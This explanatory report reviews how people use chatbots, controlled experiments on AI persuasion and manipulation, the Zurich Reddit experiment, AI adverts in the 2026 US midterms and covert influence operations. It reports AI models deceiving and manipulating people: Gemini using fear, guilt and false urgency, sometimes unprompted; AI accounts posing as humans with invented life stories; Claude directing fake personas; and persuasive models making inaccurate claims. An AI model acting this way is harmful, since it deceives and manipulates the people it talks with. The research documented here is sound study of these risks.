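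Even the strict count of 1.3 million advanced users looks less small when compared with the number of scientists. OpenAI cites a UNESCO estimate that scientists make up about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, or some eight million people. If all the advanced users were scientists, they would be about a sixth of the profession. The true fraction is lower, since some are surely students and engineers. But science has a small share of ChatGPT's messages largely because few people do it for a living.

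Researchers mostly use ChatGPT for fairly routine parts of their work. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* reports that writing and communication were the most common uses in OpenAI's data, and analysis and calculation the least common. The leading fields were computer science, data science and AI. Advanced users sent coding messages nearly twelve times as often as typical users. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* was describing researchers who used ChatGPT to develop hypotheses and communicate findings, and Codex to write code and analyse results.

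Anthropic's study of 207,049 research sessions, released in November 2026, found a different order of uses from OpenAI's. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of sessions in Claude and 48.1 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The difference could come from the users, the products or the labels. A scientist who asks for a program that fits a curve to some measurements is both coding and analysing data, and each company has to decide how to label the request.

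### Why the records cannot measure persuasion

There is no comparable count for persuasion. OpenAI's classifier has no label for politics or propaganda. The closest label covers arguments and summaries, and OpenAI's examples include "Make an argument for why the national debt is important" and a request to summarise the Book of Matthew. OpenAI then merges that label into its writing topic, so nobody can tell from the published topics how many arguments people requested.

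A better list would help only a little, because the classifier, like the model in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, can't detect the user's intent. OpenAI gives "Please shorten this paragraph" as an example of an editing request. The paragraph might come from a thesis, a charity appeal or an invented story about a candidate that could look like an ordinary news item.

The breadth of the word "persuasion" makes the problem worse. People write cover letters and apologies to a boss to change what an employer does. If all such messages were counted, persuasion might be one of the main uses of ChatGPT, but hardly anyone who worries about AI persuasion is worried about them.

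In their 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT messages to a standard list of work activities that includes selling or influencing others. Among people in sales jobs, the most common activity was making decisions and solving problems. This is mild evidence that people whose job is to persuade openly don't use ChatGPT mainly for persuasion. We can't infer anything about covert campaigns from this result.

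The exclusions make covert campaigns especially hard to find. When OpenAI catches a group using ChatGPT to write posts for fake accounts and bans it, the group's messages drop out of the sample. A careful propagandist might also stay out of the sample by deleting conversations, opting out of training, or running a downloadable model on a private computer, where no company keeps a record. OpenAI had good reasons for the exclusions, including its users' privacy, but because of them, a low figure for propaganda in data like these would not show that propaganda is rare.

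Even a perfect count of requests would not measure how many people see the results. A recipe for four people and the script for a video that four million people watch each count as one message. If, hypothetically, one message in 10,000 (0.01 per cent) asked for a misleading political post, 18 billion messages a week would produce 1.8 million posts. If each post reached a thousand people, together they would get 1.8 billion views.

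ChatGPT can also influence its users. About half of all messages ask for information or advice, including some from voters deciding how to vote, and any answer might change the user's mind. The records contain the question and the answer but not what the user believed before and afterwards, so researchers have to measure changes in belief with experiments or by asking people.

Independent researchers could still learn more than they do now. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data, and that their published analyses "often answer the lab's questions". In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the results. A group with this kind of access could ask how many conversations produce political arguments addressed to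 strangers. The answer would be a start, though it would miss conversations that disguise this purpose.

### Share of use, effort and value

Counting messages also gives small and large jobs equal weight. Anthropic measured the text that Claude reads and writes, including its internal reasoning, in work conversations. Building an app took more than three times as much text as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth as much, so an app used at least fifteen times as much text as an explanation. Technical work would therefore rank much higher by computing power than by number of conversations.

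OpenAI has estimated how long a person would take to do the task in each scientific request. In the summer of 2026, tasks of four hours or more made up nearly 7 per cent of requests from the researchers who used AI most within their field, against 3.5 per cent from other researchers. A four-hour task counts as a single request, though it could save as much labour as dozens of grammar corrections.

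The amount of labour saved does not measure the value of the work. The scientists in Anthropic's research study ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance for their results, but people used Claude most for data analysis. One successful idea may be worth more than a large amount of routine data work, and judging that requires looking at the scientific results. Rare catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, would not show up in a table of shares. OpenAI rounds its published Signals shares to the nearest tenth of a per cent, so even a separate line for advanced science, at 0.05 per cent, would appear as 0.0 or 0.1.

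Neither advanced science nor manipulation, the two halves of the popular contrast, describes what people mostly do with chatbots. Even if advanced science were fifty times as common as OpenAI counted, it would still be far less common than practical guidance, writing or information-seeking. The share of deliberate manipulation is unknown, but most of the leading uses are things like getting homework help, editing emails and looking up facts, and there is no sign in the records that propaganda is nearly as common.

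## Controlled experiments on how well AI persuades and manipulates

Researchers have run experiments on AI persuasion with well over 100,000 people, mostly on political questions. A chatbot instructed to persuade usually shifts opinion by several points within minutes, and the best models now do this better than skilled humans. It is much less clear how often people outside an experiment would stay in such a conversation.

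### The standard design

Researchers recruit adults online and pay them. Each participant reads a statement, for example that private schools should lose their tax breaks, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group chat with a model instructed to argue for the statement, while people in the control group usually chat with a model about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

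Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the treatment group finishes at 53 and the control group at 42. The effect is the difference between the two final averages, or 11 percentage points. The control group is necessary because people's answers drift when they answer the same question twice. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start.

An effect of 11 points is an average shift on the scale, not the share of people who changed sides. Everybody may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot while most didn't move. Some researchers instead report the share of people who end up supporting a policy, and those figures can't be compared directly with shifts on the scale.

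### What makes a model persuasive

In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025), 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Kobi Hackenburg, who works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), also led two of the 2026 studies below, so much of the best evidence comes from one group of researchers.

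Model size and tailoring arguments to each listener, two common worries, had fairly small effects. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added about 0.4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from tailoring or from interactive messages. In the larger study, however, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more.

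Post-training, the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, which outsiders think are the same size, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. In their own post-training, Hackenburg and his colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which had been 7.3 points. It also made a Llama model with only eight billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign can therefore build a persuasive chatbot from a free model, whatever restrictions large companies put on their own models.

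The researchers also varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

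Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of those claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

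The false claims did not necessarily cause the persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material. The researchers tested whether falsehoods increase persuasion by telling one large Llama model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than before. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science, points out that participants were just as likely to be persuaded by false claims as by true ones. If so, a campaign has little reason to correct its chatbot's mistakes.

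### Voters in three countries

AI models persuade people more easily about policy issues than about political candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion about candidates during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 5,800 people each talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, about six minutes with a model favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). According to Argyle, the best models shifted opinions on issues by roughly ten points, while the effects on candidates were several points smaller on average and less consistent.

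The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The answers moved more in Canada and Poland than in the US:

| Election | Candidate the model favoured | Difference in stated votes for that candidate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| US, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
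| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures look larger than they should because Lin and colleagues compared people who heard the case for one candidate with people who heard the case for the rival, so the difference combines the effects of both models. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, stated votes for her were 2.1 points higher after the conversation than before it. Among people who talked to the pro-Trump model, stated votes for him rose by 1.4 points.

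The models' use of facts mattered here too. In Canada, stated votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after an ordinary conversation with a model on his side, but by only 2.5 when the model had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. Argyle notes that in all three countries, models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), observe that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

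Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers typically find for video adverts. Such effects can still be small, since the average persuasive effect of a US campaign is often zero, as Argyle points out. A shift of two points could still decide a close election, but only if most voters talked with the AI.

### AI against human persuaders

It is hard to set up a fair comparison between AI and human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In the part that included human persuaders, some participants chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges, while others watched a human advocate make the same case. The models raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points and the human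 raised it by 13.5.

However, the human advocate appeared in a 30- to 60-second video. A person speaking at a normal pace says perhaps 150 words a minute, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and could answer objections. The result suggests that a campaign might do better with a chatbot than with an advert, if it can get people to use one, but it does not show that AI argues better than a person.

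Persuasiveness also varied by model, ranging on immigration from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues told models to rely on facts, an instruction that had worked well in the UK study, but found no overall benefit. The instruction may make some models more persuasive and others less. With it, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a much fairer comparison. Humans and models argued for the same UK policies on the same chat platform, and participants didn't know which they were talking to. The debaters could choose the issues. They had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers offered cash prizes of up to £1,000 and paid canvassers from a fundraising firm £140 an hour.

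| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

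The first four rows compare the humans with the AI's average effect over three experiments, about 12.9 points. The last row uses only the coaching experiment, where the AI's effect was about 13.8 points. In their first experiment, before coaching, the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points. The coaching tool showed them which of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have written. They improved by about a point, which could be chance. Of the people who opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

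The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the advantage might shrink in a phone call, where nobody can absorb 300 words in a second. The platform also stopped the humans from pasting in prepared text, a handicap that real campaigners wouldn't have. Even so, Argyle's 2025 judgement that AI was a very good but probably not superhuman persuader no longer holds for typed conversation between strangers.

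Participants were poor judges of a persuader's accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the participant thought the persuader had "lied or made things up".

### From opinions to actions

People can say they agree with a cause without giving it any money. In the last of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence.

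*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 people in the UK. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, a model tried to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

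The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, the instruction to provide information about the issue raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points, although it was among the best at changing opinions. An instruction that combined all the other strategies raised them the most, by 23.7 points. With so few strategies to compare, all of them working fairly well, the researchers could have missed a modest correlation.

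They did find a plausible reason for the mismatch. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Getting sympathisers to act is a different task from converting opponents, and most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only the second. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so these results don't show whether a chatbot could get somebody to have a vaccine or give up smoking.

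### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Most persuasion experiments measure how much the model swayed people but not whether it used fair means. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to measure both. They work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

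The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around someone, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

About a third of participants went to each of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
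- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was under orders not to deceive the person or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** participants read a set of cards that favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.

In most of the studies above, the control group read nothing about the issue. In this study it read one-sided text, so the AI's effects look smaller than they would in comparison with a neutral chat.

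In the policy studies, people rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. They then decided whether to stake a small real bonus on that choice. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could also give up some of their bonus for a trial. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

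The table gives the percentage of people who began on the opposite side and switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided cards | 31 | 35 | 46 |
| AI, non-explicit steering | 46 | 62 | 41 |
| AI, explicit steering | 49 | 65 | 55 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In finance, 327 people switched under explicit steering and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 1.87. For the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of 3.4, but the share of people who switched was less than twice as high under explicit steering (65 per cent) as with the cards (35 per cent).

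The AI did best in finance. About 60 per cent of people who had talked to it staked their bonus, compared with 52 per cent of those who had read the cards. The researchers suggest that part of this difference may have come from people understanding the funds better after a conversation, which would hardly count as manipulation. In public policy, about 40 per cent of people who had talked to the AI signed the petition, compared with 34 per cent in the control group, but the AI had no clear effect on donations.

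In health, the AI without instructions to manipulate did no better than the cards, and was worse at strengthening a preference people already had. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers think Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive, because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

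The researchers used another language model to look for manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found them in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering, so Gemini sometimes manipulated people without being told to. Manipulative replies were more than three times as common under explicit steering, but the share of people who switched sides was only slightly higher, at 49 per cent compared with 46 per cent under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

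There are several possible reasons. Both versions of the model also made ordinary arguments, and the count of people who switched includes both those who responded to an argument and those who responded to a scare tactic. If argument accounts for most of the persuasion, as the studies of checkable claims suggest, adding scare tactics will change little. Some tactics may also backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's side if their conversations included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the model attacked an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. The model might have tried guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

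The measurement is also unreliable. The judging model agreed with experts about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but on a set of harder cases it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57 per cent of the time, and those raters often disagreed with the experts too. Errors like these would make any real link between tactics and success look weaker than it is.

The health results are a reason not to dismiss the tactics altogether, since 55 per cent of people switched under explicit steering and only 41 per cent without it. The researchers didn't count tactics in the health conversations, so we can't tell which ones made the difference, or whether the explicit instructions just made a dull chatbot more engaging.

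Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an existing view but more likely to sign up for something or give money. Most other research on AI persuasion uses British and American participants, so its findings may not apply well to other countries.

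Akbulut and colleagues are right to want to both count manipulative phrases and measure changes of mind. A company that only counted phrases could reduce the count without making its model any less influential, and one that only measured changes of mind would penalise a model for being informative. Neither measurement shows whether the person ended up worse off.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

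The best-known beneficial result is the conspiracy-theory experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in Science in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to those reasons. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reports that belief fell by 20 per cent. Bengio and colleagues report a fall of 16.5 points, which is also about a fifth of a starting belief in the low eighties. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims true.

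An effect of 16.5 points is very large by the standards of this field. If a chatbot had moved people that far towards a conspiracy theory, the same number would look like proof of danger. We therefore can't judge whether a persuasive effect is harmful from its size alone. We also need to know whether the claims were true, whether the chatbot was honest about its purpose, and whether people would still accept the change in their views if they knew how it happened.

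Costello and colleagues went on to test whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Participants discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

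This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict harmful persuasion without losing the useful kind. A rule requiring accuracy would hamper a chatbot that promotes a false theory much more than one that debunks it. But it wouldn't stop a chatbot that frightens a parent with true stories, and it would help little on questions of value, where neither side is false.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to humans. Some comments included invented life stories, such as those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black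 man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. Unlike the paid studies, this was a field test in which people had come to the forum of their own accord, were unpaid, and were hearing arguments from other users at the same time. But users of r/ChangeMyView have asked for their views to be challenged, which most people on the internet have not. The invented biographies also make the result hard to interpret, since a reader may have been swayed by the claim that the commenter was a rape survivor rather than by the argument. The researchers decided not to publish the full study after the protests, so outsiders can't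 determine how much the biographies mattered.

The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in April 2025 and objected that nobody had consented, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the AI had posed as a victim of abuse in front of readers who might have been victims themselves. One of the researchers' prompts had falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

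The researchers' defence is weak. They might have learned something important about covert persuasion, but they did so by practising it on strangers. There were also less intrusive ways to study the same forum. Dönmez and Falenska had language models write replies to old posts and compared them with human replies that had earned a delta. In 83 per cent of cases, paid raters thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the original poster's mind. This method deceived nobody, but it provides weaker evidence than a real change of opinion because the raters were guessing what would persuade someone else.

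### What paid experiments leave out

Paying participants makes them more likely to engage with a chatbot. In the Science study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so they must have found the conversation tolerable. But they had already set aside time for a survey. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) acknowledges that real effects may depend on whether people are willing to have long, effortful conversations about politics. Few voters seem to have such conversations with a campaign's chatbot, and many dislike campaigns using AI at all.

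An AI's persuasiveness may also depend on whether people know it is trying to persuade them. Participants in the three-country election study knew this, according to Nature Asia. Knowing might have made them more guarded, in which case a covert chatbot would be more persuasive. It might also have made them more willing to listen, because they had agreed to the attempt.

Most researchers measure opinion straight after the conversation, but the effects fade. In the Science study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly longer. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted much better and was still present after two months. The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with debaters and canvassers, whose participants Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months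 after the opinion experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. A single conversation in spring would therefore do little to change an autumn election, though one in the final week might keep most of its effect. Nobody has yet tested the effect of talking to a persuasive chatbot every day for a year.

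Participants in the paid political experiments also heard from only one side. A voter in a real campaign hears from both, and if both have equally good chatbots, the effects may largely cancel out. The 2026 conspiracy study is weak evidence for this, because a second conversation that corrected the first reversed the beliefs the first had created. A more realistic election experiment would give each participant two conversations a week apart, one from each side, and then measure the remaining effect.

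## Observed elections and influence campaigns

Political advertisers used far more AI-made material in the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in 2024, but there is little evidence that it changed any result. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a message, distrust it or hear the other side's reply. Nobody assigns them at random to see it, so researchers can count adverts, fake accounts and questions to chatbots but can rarely tell how many votes any of these changed.

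### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes that total from the journalism institute Poynter and reports that it was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections. The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns had spent almost nothing before. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

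AI adverts were still a small part of the campaign. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported that in late October the tracking firm AdImpact put total spending on political advertising at more than $10 billion, which would make the AI share less than 2 per cent. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) gives a total of just over $7 billion, which would make the share nearer 3 per cent.

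Most of the $187 million went to airtime and online placement, not AI. The same slots would have cost about as much for ads made with actors and a film crew. The figure therefore shows how often campaigns chose AI footage, but gives little indication of how much extra persuasion they got for their money.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts AI adverts identified through news reports, AI disclaimers and signs of AI in footage the project already monitors, and adds AdImpact's estimate of the spending on each one. The project had found 33 adverts by May, 164 by early September and 220 by mid-October. These counts are too low because nobody can reliably recognise subtle uses of AI, and the method misses adverts for which AI wrote only the script. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 83 per cent of political professionals used AI tools at work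 at least once a week, so AI probably contributed to far more of the campaign than is visible in the footage.

Only 27 per cent of the 220 adverts carried a disclaimer. In the September count, adverts without one made up 69 per cent of the total but 78 per cent of the spending. Average spending was roughly $550,000 per advert without a disclaimer and $350,000 per advert with one, so viewers were less likely to see a disclaimer than the advert counts suggest.

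The presence or absence of a disclaimer doesn't determine whether an advert is fair or deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, the campaign of the Republican Ken Paxton released a lifelike video of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis at a desk. Dale Leal notes that Talarico had made the quoted remarks in the past, but the scene was invented. A notice about AI appeared only after 20 seconds, so anyone who stopped watching before then missed it. A separate group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI adverts that mocked Talarico. PolitiFact reports that in one, he appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him.

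Republican advertisers paid for 81 per cent of the adverts in Wesleyan's October count, and Poynter's later figure was 90 per cent. Republicans then lost heavily, and Talarico won his race. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, quotes Republican strategists who think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

The election result is weak evidence about whether the adverts worked. Without them, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if the adverts annoyed people. The result does count against the idea that a large number of deepfakes is enough to defeat a candidate, especially as Talarico's side was also outspent. Wesleyan Media Project found that pro-Democratic advertisers accounted for 27 per cent of spending in the Texas race in early October and 33 per cent later that month. To isolate the effect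 of AI, a campaign would have to show an AI advert in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional version of the same advert in others.

AI footage may also hurt the campaign that uses it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), thought Paxton would probably have done better to rely on Talarico's own words, because voters of both parties distrust AI. But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says in the same article that an advert can affect viewers emotionally even when they recognise it as synthetic. If she is right, disclaimers will not remove all of an advert's influence.

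### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns also used AI to hold conversations with voters. The team of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters, although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't support. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes his campaign as one of a growing number using AI this way. A campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The system can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

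This resembles the experiments in which chatbots shifted opinions by several points much more closely than a video advert does. The main difference is that participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation and were being paid, while a voter who gets an unexpected text from a politician can delete it. The share of recipients who reply more than once is therefore more informative than the number of texts sent, but campaigns have little reason to publish it.

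KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports concerns about privacy and transparency when campaigns use AI to personalise messages. In the large UK experiment, personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. Campaigns may be collecting a lot of voter data for very little extra persuasion, although the data could also help them decide whom to text.

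### Covert influence operations

Campaigns that hide who is behind them are harder to study than open campaigning. AI companies have unusual access to evidence about them because some of the operators use the companies' products. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, described five covert operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by a commercial firm in Israel. The operations had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as writing comments and articles, translating text and fixing code.

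OpenAI compared how far the operations had spread using the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. The scale runs from category 1, for operations that stay within one community on one platform, to category 6, for those that provoke a policy change or a risk of violence. None of the five got beyond category 2, in which an operation either appears on several platforms without catching on or catches on within only one. In August 2024 OpenAI banned the accounts behind another Iranian operation, which had written about the US presidential election. Most of its social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments.

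Anthropic described a more automated case in 2025. A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote material for the personas and decided when each one should like, share or comment on real users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, but the operator seems to have wanted a lasting presence more than viral posts, so judging the operation by virality may understate its success.

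Low engagement was common before language models too. A 2022 report covered pro-Western operations with ties to the Pentagon. Twitter and Meta had removed more than 100 of the operators' accounts, some of which used AI-generated profile photos. The operators also set up fake news outlets. A Lawfare article by someone who co-wrote the report describes their efforts as mostly unsuccessful. Covert operators already had plenty of text to post but struggled to get anyone to read it, and making text easier to produce does not solve that problem.

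Cheap automation could help with distribution, however. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, considers AI-powered influence "no longer experimental but operational". It gives the example of Doublespeed, a system that combines generated text and images with tools for managing accounts, distributing posts and simulating engagement. This is good evidence that such services exist, but not that they persuade anyone. Simulated engagement also makes likes and shares harder to interpret, since some may come from other fake accounts.

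A larger problem is that investigators can only study the operations they find, and the most successful ones may never be found. A list of failures therefore doesn't show that covert operations usually fail. But undetected operations aren't necessarily very successful either. A post that reaches tens of millions of people attracts journalists and investigators, so very large operations are probably harder to hide than small ones. Conversations with individual users are easier to miss. In the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, AI accounts argued with users for months, and the forum's moderators learned about it from the researchers themselves.

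The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, concluded in early 2026 that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely, and that this use may grow as models improve. That still seems reasonable after the midterms. AI adverts and AI texting have clearly become more common, but much of this was open campaigning, and nobody has shown that most of it involved deceit or pressure.

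### What happened in earlier elections

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, examined the European elections of 2024 and found almost no evidence that AI had affected them, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024). The institute had identified only 16 AI fakes that went viral during the UK general election. Many people had expected AI to cause serious trouble that year. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that 16 American states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and that experts warned about deepfakes of candidates.

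A research review from the Social Science Research Council reaches a similar conclusion about the United States. It lists several incidents, including Russian attempts at interference and a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in a primary. But it finds that many expected threats did not appear in large numbers and that AI did not affect the outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. A candidate might, for example, have used AI to translate a speech. For most of the deceptive cases, they argued, someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or giving a real photograph a false caption.

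These collections are small and probably unrepresentative. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the 2024 presidential election. A team at Purdue University that also collected posts by ordinary users had just under 500, going back to 2017. Brookings considers even that collection nowhere near representative of the political AI content online. A low count reflects how hard examples are to find as well as how many exist.

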